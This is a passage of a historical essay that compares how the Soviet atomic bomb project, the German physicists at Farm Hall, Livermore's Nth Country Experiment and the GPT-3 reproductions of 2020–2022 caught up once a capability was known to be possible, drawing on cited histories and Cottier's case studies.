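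The Smyth Report showed followers which routes had succeeded. The Americans had pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, without knowing which would work. Peierls counted the report among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between them. Kurchatov decided to follow the same course as the Manhattan Project and work on both plutonium and enriched uranium.

The report probably contained little that was new to Kurchatov and the few others who saw the intelligence. It was more useful to everyone else, because they could read and discuss it openly. The German chemists refining uranium near Moscow changed their purification method when the report reached them, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957).

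The publication also makes it harder to measure how much it helped to learn from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Physicists around the world had only that news for a few days before they could buy what was in effect a list of the approaches that had worked.

### Uranium and the people who could refine it

In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. Its first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor would need 150. No Soviet agency had prospected seriously for the metal, and nobody knew where the rest would come from.

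Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to defeated Germany to look for uranium. They learned from a Berlin factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where it had gone. Soviet military counterintelligence arrested and interrogated one of the company's managers, who said it was in a town called Neustadt. There were about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists found nothing in the first nine they visited. In the tenth, they found barrels containing more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery's warehouse. They kept looking after nine failures because they knew the uranium existed and had a short list of places where it might be.

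In all, Soviet teams found about 300 tons of uranium compounds. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed this saved the project a year. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from an area the Soviet army was about to occupy. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and more than 250 teams searched the Soviet Union itself. Reed and Kramish put the Soviet uranium stock at 5 tonnes in 1945 and 6,800 tonnes in 1955.

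The Soviet Union also took German scientists, some of them against their will. Nikolaus Riehl, who had directed research at the main German uranium producer, agreed to go to Berlin with two Soviet officers for what was supposed to be a few days of discussions. He did not return home for ten years. The CIA concluded in 1957 that Riehl's group had probably brought forward the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour. But the CIA found no sign that the Germans had contributed directly to plutonium production and doubted that they had contributed to weapons, and the Soviet authorities kept them away from both.

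The project's dates support the view that the supply of materials determined when the bomb would be ready. The experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946 and the production reactor in June 1948. By the end of June 1949 there was enough plutonium for one bomb, and the test followed two months later. Finishing the design a year earlier would have saved almost no time, because there would have been no plutonium for the bomb.

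Kurchatov's first chain reaction came four years and three weeks after the American one of December 1942, and the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the American test. Nearly all of the lag therefore existed before the first Soviet reactor started, while Kurchatov waited for uranium and, until August 1945, for the government to take an interest. From reactor to test, the Soviet project took 32 months and the American one 31, even though the Soviet team had the American design and the Americans had started without one. The Soviet team was working in a ruined country with a much smaller industrial base, so the stolen information may have made up for the difference in resources. Even with that information, the project missed Kurchatov's original target of 1947.

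### How much time espionage saved

According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. This would mean the spies saved two or three years. Kovalchuk and colleagues put the saving at about one year.

Since the end of the Soviet Union, Russians have argued bitterly about whether scientists or spies deserve the credit for the first Soviet bomb. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that people saw this as part of a larger question about whether Russian science had made a real contribution or the country was condemned to catch up by stealing and borrowing from the West. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), reject the claim that intelligence was responsible for the bomb. Barkovsky, the intelligence veteran, publicly took the scientists'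 side. He agreed that intelligence had saved time but said that the scientists had solved the scientific problems.

Reed and Kramish, who were in the audience, had doubts about such testimony. Speaker after speaker said that they had worked without foreign intelligence, but they had little way of knowing, because Kurchatov had disguised it as his own ideas. Other writers give the spies more credit. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples of Soviet nuclear weapons*, considers foreign experience, which came mainly from intelligence reports, as essential as the efforts of the scientists and the state. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor and the bomb as almost exact copies of American ones.

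The estimated savings can't simply be added together, because much of the work went on in parallel and a saving brings the final date forward only if it speeds up the slowest part. Adding one to three years for espionage, one for the German uranium and six to twelve months for the German chemists gives two and a half to five years, which would mean that without this help the test would have taken place between 1952 and 1954. But the uranium that Khariton found and the metal that Riehl refined both went towards the same reactors, so those two savings may overlap. If producing plutonium was the slowest part, the most valuable intelligence may have been what helped with the reactors, although the bomb design gets most of the attention.

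All of these estimates assume that Hiroshima happened and that the crash programme followed, so none of them measures the effect of the demonstration itself. Without Hiroshima, Kurchatov's laboratory would presumably have gone on growing by a few hundred people at a time, and it's hard to believe that it would have produced a bomb by 1952, but no historian cited here estimates the delay. The historian Michael Gordin observes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that every country that built a bomb after 1945 knew that it was possible, yet none has done it in less time than the Manhattan Project. This fits the earlier point that knowing something is possible gets searches started and keeps them going but doesn't necessarily shorten them. The comparison is rough, because few of these countries could spend as much as the United States had. The German scientists interned in England in 1945 and a later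 experiment at Livermore in California provide better evidence of what physicists can do when they know little more than that a bomb is possible.

### American forecasts

While the Soviet project was under way, Americans were trying to guess how long it would take. Gordin has collected their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
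| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | 2 to 5 years | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

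Almost all of the forecasts put the first Soviet bomb too late. Vandenberg's put it too early, but he soon changed his estimate to about five years. Compton added that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union still had no bomb by 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this had been a bad guess.

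People with access to more secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Groves knew, as most forecasters did not, that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and did not think that a devastated economy could build a nuclear industry. He was right that uranium and industry would hold the project up. But known uranium was scarce mainly because hardly anyone had looked for it. Groves also considered only what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, whereas Stalin was prepared to sacrifice civilian needs and use prisoners to build the plants.

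None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters, but Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account. Groves's estimate of 5 to 20 years was for a powerful country that "had no particular ideas" about how to do the work, which is close to a follower that knows only that a bomb is possible. The Soviet Union had many such ideas, most of them from the American project. If Holloway is right that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, then Szilard, Bethe and Seitz made a good forecast for that case. Gordin gives the physicists less credit. In his view, they judged the physics correctly, but the delays came from mining and industry, and their forecast was nearly right because Stalin could speed those up by force.

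Forecasters also disagreed, often without noticing, about whether "having the bomb" meant understanding how to build one, testing one or possessing a stockpile. Many settled on five years and kept repeating it, so that five years from 1945 became five years from 1948. The RAND analysts who had read the Soviet journals thought it was a mistake to be surprised in 1949. Given how much Soviet physicists had known in 1940, they wrote, perhaps Americans should have wondered why the bomb took so long.

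### The hydrogen bomb

The stolen information about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb that draws on nuclear fusion, was misleading. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for it that were two years old. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study the weapon. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, but the physicist Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not. Soviet scientists kept trying to make the stolen design work until early 1954, but failed. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953.

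Bethe wrote in 1952 that every important point of the early American programme had proved wrong, and that Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs would have met the same failure. Fuchs had also passed on one idea that later became central to the successful American design, but neither the Soviet physicists nor the Americans recognised its importance at the time.

The hydrogen bomb also helps to separate the two effects of Hiroshima, certainty that a bomb was possible and fear of an American monopoly. In the summer of 1949 leading Soviet physicists told Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria was preoccupied with the coming atomic test and did nothing. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and before the end of February Stalin had signed two decrees to build one. Nobody had yet shown that a hydrogen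 bomb would work, so the announcement didn't prove that one was possible, but knowing that a rival intended to build one was enough to make it a Soviet priority.

When the Americans demonstrated a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, Soviet scientists were not sure what kind of explosion it had been, and Holloway finds that they learned nothing of interest from it. By the spring of 1954, Soviet aircraft were collecting radioactive debris, and the scientists could tell that a powerful American test in the Pacific had been thermonuclear. At about the same time, they found the principle of their own full-scale hydrogen bomb. Holloway's 1996 article connects this discovery with the realisation that the older design was hopeless, but in 2018 he thought the American test had probably prompted it.

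The Soviet scientists did not get the design from the debris. In November 1955, shortly before testing the new bomb, Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. They believed the Americans probably had, judging by the size of the American explosions.

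## What physicists worked out without secrets: Farm Hall and the Nth Country Experiment

In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. All but one had worked on fission or uranium during the war, and they thought they were well ahead of the Allies. They had no spies in the American project. For about three hours on the evening of 6 August, they had heard little more than that the Allies had built an atomic bomb, and hidden microphones recorded what they said about it.

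The Farm Hall record is incomplete. The British transcribed only the conversations they considered important and then reused the discs. They kept little of the original German, so historians work mostly from English translations of extracts, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022).

### The news reaches Farm Hall

Shortly before dinner, the officer in charge told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others at the table, who did not believe it. Werner Heisenberg, the most influential scientist in the German project, asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". It had not, so he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and that some dilettante in America was bluffing, as Bernstein and Cassidy show from the transcripts in *Bomb Apologetics*.

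Heisenberg had some reason to doubt it. In May he had asked Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist leading the Allied search for German nuclear research, about American work on a bomb. Goudsmit replied that there had been more important things to do, as Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, recount. Heisenberg had also dismissed an earlier rumour. About a year before Hiroshima, a Foreign Office official told him that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and he answered with complete conviction that this was impossible. (The next day he recalled telling an SS officer in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible.)

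Over dinner, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, made an argument close to Wiener's. If the bomb was easy to make and the Allies knew it, he said, they would also know that the Germans would soon find out how. But he too doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium.

The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them. Walker points out in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that it contained very little science. But it gave the cost as £500 million, and the scientists were soon quoting figures for the workforce. They used these figures to guess the method. The chemist Paul Harteck suggested that the Americans had separated uranium with a hundred thousand copies of a known laboratory instrument. Heisenberg thought this plausible, since 180,000 people seemed to have worked on the bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy confirm that Harteck was on the right track. Weizsäcker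 had already guessed at dinner that separation was the important step, because Allied interrogators had shown so much interest in it.

A newspaper report also misled them. On 7 August Weizsäcker read that the Allies could not yet control atomic energy. According to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, he inferred that they had no working reactor and that German reactor research would still be valuable. But the Americans had been running reactors since December 1942.

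### Why Germany had not tried

These scientists had known for years that a bomb might be possible. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that building one would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand, and the government gave up the idea. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that they would not have had the moral courage in the spring of 1942 to ask for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, admired the Americans for risking so many millions. He said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off.

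Bagge was describing the risk that deters the doubtful developer in the 20-approach example. A demonstration would have removed much of that risk, but by 1942 it would probably have come too late. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means whatever its physicists knew, and that even a few plutonium bombs would have required an aggressive project by about mid-1940.

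The prisoners' statements about their wartime beliefs are not entirely reliable. Within two days of Hiroshima they had agreed on a memorandum about their work, and over the following days they developed the story that they had never really wanted a bomb. Max von Laue, the one prisoner who had taken no part in the uranium work, later called this the *Lesart*, or "version". Bagge said privately that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to claim he had not wanted the project to succeed. He said that might be true of Weizsäcker, but not of all of them.

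### Heisenberg's eight days

Late on 6 August, Hahn asked Heisenberg how the bomb worked. Heisenberg admitted that he had never calculated how much material it would need, because he had never believed that anyone could get uranium-235 pure enough. He then did the calculation on the spot and got about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that he made an arithmetic error and that his method, which was also wrong, gives 13 tons, three more than any bomber of the war could carry.

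On 14 August, Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture with a new calculation of the critical mass. His estimate had fallen from tons to kilograms, and his reasoning was much closer to the truth, although Walker notes that the estimate was still not accurate.

By then Heisenberg knew more than that a bomb was possible. He knew the bomb's power and what it had cost, and he had spent a week reading newspapers and talking with colleagues. He also knew that an aircraft had carried the bomb, which rules out an answer of 13 tons. And he had worked on reactor theory since 1939.

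How much the news helped Heisenberg depends on what he had understood before, which historians and physicists have debated for decades. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation during the war. Popp and colleagues agree, and add that nobody in the German project had done any work on the physics of a bomb. Even Gottstein (2016), whose *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* is sympathetic to him, accepts that Heisenberg never calculated a precise figure, but presents this as restraint and says he was relieved to escape a moral decision.

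Meyer and Schwarz think Heisenberg knew the answer was in kilograms. A German army report of early 1942 contains an estimate of about the right size, which they and Walker attribute to him. Hahn also objected at dinner on 6 August that Heisenberg used to give him a much smaller figure. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that Heisenberg was hiding what he knew because he suspected the British were listening and hoped to bargain with German research. But a month earlier, when another prisoner wondered about microphones, Heisenberg had laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to think he was concealing a deeper understanding. Meyer and Schwarz concede that there is no hard evidence that he had worked out the theory, only that he easily could have.

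The two sides' best evidence is compatible. Heisenberg may have had a rough figure in 1942 but no theory to support it, which would explain why he couldn't reconstruct it when Hahn asked. Walker makes a milder defence, attributing much of the confusion that evening to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. He argues that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. The physicist Cameron Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, rejects this comparison because British and American reports had covered the main problems by the end of 1941.

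If Heisenberg had no theory before Hiroshima, he produced one in eight days, after nearly six years without one. But the calculation was quick for a good physicist with or without the news. Frisch and Peierls had done similar work in Birmingham in 1940, apparently in a few days, before anybody knew that a bomb would work. Hiroshima gave Heisenberg a reason to do the calculation, either because he now knew that the material was obtainable or, if Gottstein is right, because the calculation could no longer give Hitler a bomb. If he had known the rough answer all along, the news saved him even less work.

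That night the prisoners also guessed how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Heisenberg thought that good Soviet physicists could do it too, since separating the uranium was the whole problem. Weizsäcker and his colleague Karl Wirtz thought it would take them at least ten years, but it took four.

### Three physicists at Livermore

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out whether a few well-trained physicists could produce a credible bomb design with modest effort and no access to classified information. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American officials worried about which "Nth country" would be next.

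It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who started half-time that May. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had received their doctorates in 1964 for work in other areas of physics. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. He had tried hard to impress his interviewer with what little nuclear physics he knew, and the man's indifference to his ignorance puzzled him until he learned about the experiment.

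*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the rules, which allowed the team to use any unclassified source. The team could ask the laboratory for calculations and for the results of imagined experiments, but had to specify exactly what they wanted. The team and the supervising committee communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares the committee, which never volunteered information, to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the driver is heading the wrong way.

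This made the work slower than in a real project. The physicists spent a lot of time wording requests, and at first they put some off for fear of looking foolish. But they also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and they recorded every possible hint, including a colleague's odd paperweight. They remarked that none of these hints would have counted as a leak if it had come from someone ignorant of weapon design. They paid attention only because they knew the people around them had the answer.

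The laboratory had planned for the experiment to take one year. The team had a first complete design after about a year and a half and submitted the final one in December 1966, after two and a half years. The work took three person-years, almost half of it spent writing reports. The team kept underestimating how long the remaining work would take, and wrote that if they had known, they would have submitted an earlier version.

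They had also chosen the harder of two well-known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and could have finished the other much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the two Livermore physicists who evaluated the design, observed that a government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

### Did the design work?

The experiment ended on 10 April 1967 with a hypothetical test, in which the laboratory calculated what the bomb would have done. Government censors have removed the numbers and most of the evaluation. In what remains, Eby and Germain disagree with some of the team's figures and consider its confidence in the predicted yield unwarranted. But the laboratory declared the experiment a success. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Frank later told the designers that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang",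 of the same order as Hiroshima. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967), a State Department official who attended a briefing, called the design workable and noted that the team had used the laboratory's computers. Nobody built the bomb, so the verdict rests on calculations by experts who had tested many others.

The team compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who were far more numerous and experienced and included some of the world's best physicists. They wrote that their own advantages were knowing that a bomb could be built and having a large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. The experiment can't show how much each advantage helped, because there was no second team that had the literature but doubted that a bomb was possible, or that knew it was possible but had only the literature of 1945. The literature was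 certainly a great help, since a 1960 public report on the spread of nuclear weapons already contained the basic concepts that made up the first of the team's three stages of understanding.

Selden wrote that perhaps the most important thing he brought to the project was a belief about designing a nuclear explosive, and Dobson said the same applied to him, but the censors deleted what the belief was.

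The team also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they saw no way to design a credible one without testing, although they thought further study might change their minds. Knowing that fission and hydrogen bombs both existed had not made them equally easy to design. The comparison is rough, because the hydrogen bomb is a harder problem and the team had spent much less time on it.

The result also depended on who the three were. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. He ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

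### Knowing and building

Livermore told the team to assume that someone could make any material in any shape. This excluded most of a real country's costs. An appendix to the report puts the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The three person-years of design work cost almost nothing by comparison.

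The costs of the Manhattan Project were similarly lopsided. Popp and colleagues give about $74 million for Los Alamos to the end of 1945, $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford and $1.2 billion for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, out of about $2 billion in all. Los Alamos therefore took less than 4 per cent of the money, which paid for making working bombs as well as working out how to build them. A follower that got the entire output of Los Alamos free would still have had to pay more than 96 per cent of the total. The Soviet project was in much the same position, since it had an American design before it had enough uranium for a reactor.

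However, some of the money spent on factories went towards finding out which methods worked. The Americans considered four main ways of separating uranium, dropped one in late 1943 and built huge plants for the other three. A follower that knew which to choose could have saved part of the $1.2 billion. It would still have needed a plant and the power to run it. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States.

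## The reproductions of GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

As with the bomb, designing GPT-3 cost less than building it. OpenAI announced the language model on 28 May 2020, and it worked in much the same way as GPT-2, which the company had released the year before. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and had learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for GPT-2.

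OpenAI described the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The title refers to a way of using the model in which a user types a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model continues the pattern without further training. On some tasks, GPT-3 did about as well this way as the best models trained specifically for them. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly could not perform tasks this way. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarizes a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more data.

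OpenAI had some reason to expect an improvement. In January 2020 its researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how far a language model's errors fall as developers add parameters, text and compute. But the formulas only cover how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Nobody knew which abilities would come with better predictions, and finding out required a training run that cost millions of dollars. That run corresponds to the last experiment in the 20-approach example, an expensive test of an old method at a much larger scale that a doubtful developer may never run.

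OpenAI published GPT-3's design, its training settings, the sources of its text and the amount of compute used. It did not release the trained model, the training code, the prepared text or the software that divided the work among thousands of chips. From the summer of 2020, selected outsiders could use GPT-3 over the internet. Followers therefore had a paper and a usable product, which is far more than the knowledge that such a model was possible.

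### The models that followed

Over the next 27 months, developers in at least six countries announced models of a similar kind.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Access to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | International | Up to 6 billion | Open download |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others | China | 207 billion | Closed at full size |
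| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 billion | Closed |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | Use over the internet |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 billion | Use over the internet |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 530 billion | Closed |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 280 billion | Closed |
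| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | 260 billion | Closed |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | International | 20 billion | Open download |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | United States | 540 billion | Closed |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | United States | 175 billion | Download for approved researchers |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | International, with French state funding | 176 billion | Open download |
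| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with Zhipu AI | China | 130 billion | Download on request |

Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on about 40 billion tokens of text, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used about a sixth of the compute, so it was almost certainly the weaker model. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ by a factor of ten, so it's hard to say whether Naver had matched GPT-3.

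Of these developers, only Meta and EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, clearly set out to replicate GPT-3. Naver wanted a Korean model, and Inspur and Baidu wanted Chinese ones. DeepMind, Google and Microsoft built larger models, because a laboratory gets little credit for repeating a rival's result.

### Cottier's case studies

The most detailed study of these models is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, mainly between April and August 2022. He examined nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and surveyed others more briefly. He drew on public sources and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

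Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was of the same general type and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3. By September 2022 he had found 13, including GPT-3. All came from companies that specialised in AI and had more than $10 million, or from collaborations with such companies. The count leaves out unannounced models. Anthropic, for example, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, may have matched it in 2021 without telling anyone.

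He acknowledged that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition, and that this was his first large project of this kind. But he gave a range for nearly every estimate and explained most of them, so a reader can see which ones rest on data.

Cottier's two main results are how long other developers took to surpass GPT-3 and how long they took to replicate it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. An explicit replication took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had an identical design, was trained from scratch, and performed within 2 per cent of the original. OPT-175B narrowly qualified, with accuracy about 2 per cent lower on average over 14 benchmarks.

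The first lag, seven months, runs from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020, but it depends heavily on which events one counts from. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until it published *Scaling Language Models* (2021) a year later, so going by public announcements, it was a year and a half behind OpenAI. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, when outsiders had at most press reports of its unreleased work, and that it could have published four months earlier than it did. By that estimate, DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3.

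Meta published its reproduction 23 months after GPT-3's announcement, but it did not start work for about the first 16 of those months. The project took 78 days from start to trained model, including 33 days for the final run, and publication followed about four months later. A follower that urgently wanted a copy could have begun much sooner, though it would have had to use older chips and write more of its own software.

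### Publicity and its effect

Cottier also ranked the factors that made it easier or more likely for developers to build these models. He put publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated compute and free software for large training runs. Compute was the biggest obstacle, followed by the shortage of people who knew how to run such large projects.

GPT-3's publicity came from demonstrations on Twitter rather than from the paper. OpenAI's team had written the paper to avoid hype, and the company did not publish its usual blog post for important results. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. Then people with early access began posting examples on Twitter, the most popular of which showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Searches peaked in the third week of July. Specialists could learn nothing new about the method from the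 posts, since the paper had been public since May. In Bostrom's terms, the demonstrations drew attention to an idea and data that the paper had already disclosed.

Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. This is one of the few published attempts to quantify how much a demonstration helped other AI developers.

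Cottier first calculated how far ahead of its time GPT-3 was from three estimates. If training compute had kept growing at its average rate, a training run of GPT-3's size would have been due about 25 months later. But ambitious projects often used ten times the average compute, and for such a project GPT-3 was only about two months early. Finally, a researcher at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner than they otherwise would have gone. He weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which gave 11 months, with an interval of 5 to 17.

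The three answers differ considerably, which the average does not show. Cottier gave the most weight to the answer he thought closest to what he was trying to measure, and that answer implies that GPT-3 was barely ahead of schedule. Both calculations also use trends in compute, so they estimate when somebody might have made a model of that size, not when other laboratories would have become convinced that it was worth the money.

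Cottier got the six-month estimate by adjusting the 11-month one by judgement, so the two are not independent. He lowered the figure because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising, and because the large laboratories had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans. The resulting range of 1 to 18 months includes both a trivial effect and a very large one. He also couldn't separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the publicity.

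### What the rich laboratories lacked

There is better evidence for what held DeepMind and Google back than for how long it held them back. Both already had the chips, the engineers and the text. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Google announced Meena, a conversational model trained with about a third of the compute later used for GPT-3. Turc told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to build a GPT-3 equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Rethink Priorities therefore concludes that the two laboratories lacked only the insight that such models were useful and that making them larger brought predictable benefits. Cottier thinks nothing else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made a significant difference to them.

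If that is right, GPT-3 comes closer than the Soviet bomb to showing how much a follower gains just from knowing that a capability is achievable. DeepMind and Google gained very little except conviction, but it was conviction about a particular method. They learned that a well-known type of model became broadly capable when made a hundred times larger, which gave them a hint about where to search as well as proof that the capability was achievable. If OpenAI had shown the same abilities but concealed how it had achieved them, many researchers would no doubt have guessed that the model was a bigger GPT-2, if only from the name. Some would have suspected a new technique and spent time looking for it.

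One objection to using Gopher as evidence is that its team started before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the team, joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, about seven months before GPT-3 was published. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he joined, because it wanted to use them in AI safety research. Gopher's seven-month lag behind GPT-3 is therefore the time DeepMind needed to finish work already under way, not the time a follower needs after hearing the news.

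The objection is right about the lag, but it does less to weaken the claim that GPT-3 mattered. Irving also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", and the Gopher paper names GPT-3 as its inspiration. A small group can begin such work on its own initiative, but training a 280-billion-parameter model uses much of a company's computing equipment for weeks. In the 20-approach example, news of success does not reduce the number of tries a committed searcher needs, but it makes them easier to fund. Irving's remark describes this kind of effect. He did not specify whether the push came from the publication, the later publicity, or what people at DeepMind already knew about GPT-3 before OpenAI announced it.

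Google is a better example of a laboratory that needed persuading. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months after GPT-3's publication to produce PaLM, a much better model, and he attributes the delay to lack of interest. Google then spent more on a single language model than either OpenAI or DeepMind had. It seems to have had the means to act all along, and to have acted once it believed the result. But 18 months is slow if Google lacked only belief, because GPT-3 had been famous since July 2020. Either Google took a long time to believe in large language models, or other things delayed it, such as existing plans for its chips.

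Cottier concludes that independent discovery played no significant part in these reproductions. After GPT-3 was published in May 2020, no other developer announced a comparable model for a full year, which was long enough to start one from nothing. A rival that was already about to publish would probably have done so within a few months, perhaps with some improvement to make its model look new. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have discovered either the scaling laws or a model like GPT-3 about six months later, again with a range of 1 to 18 months.

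### Why OPT-175B was cheaper

Meta spent far less on its replication of GPT-3 than OpenAI had spent on the original. Cottier's estimates follow, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | GPT-3 divided by OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M to $33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M to $2.3M) | 7.1 |
| All compute, including trials | $49M ($15M to $130M) | $6M ($4M to $10M) | 8.2 |
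| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 2.3 |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days | 1.2 |

The cost estimate for OPT-175B's final run is fairly reliable because Meta published the project's logbook. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used the logbook to calculate a cost of $1.98 million, from 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour. Meta's own paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports that developing the model had only a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint.

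Better chips explain most of the fall. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent by 2022. The A100's top speed is two and a half times higher, and one version also has two and a half times the memory, so a developer needs fewer chips to hold the model. Cottier puts the combined advantage at up to six times, which would account for nearly all of the sevenfold fall. If only speed mattered, software, cheaper access to chips and skill in using them would have to explain the remaining factor of 2.8. The actual advantage is presumably somewhere in between, but Meta would have had it even if GPT-3 had never existed.

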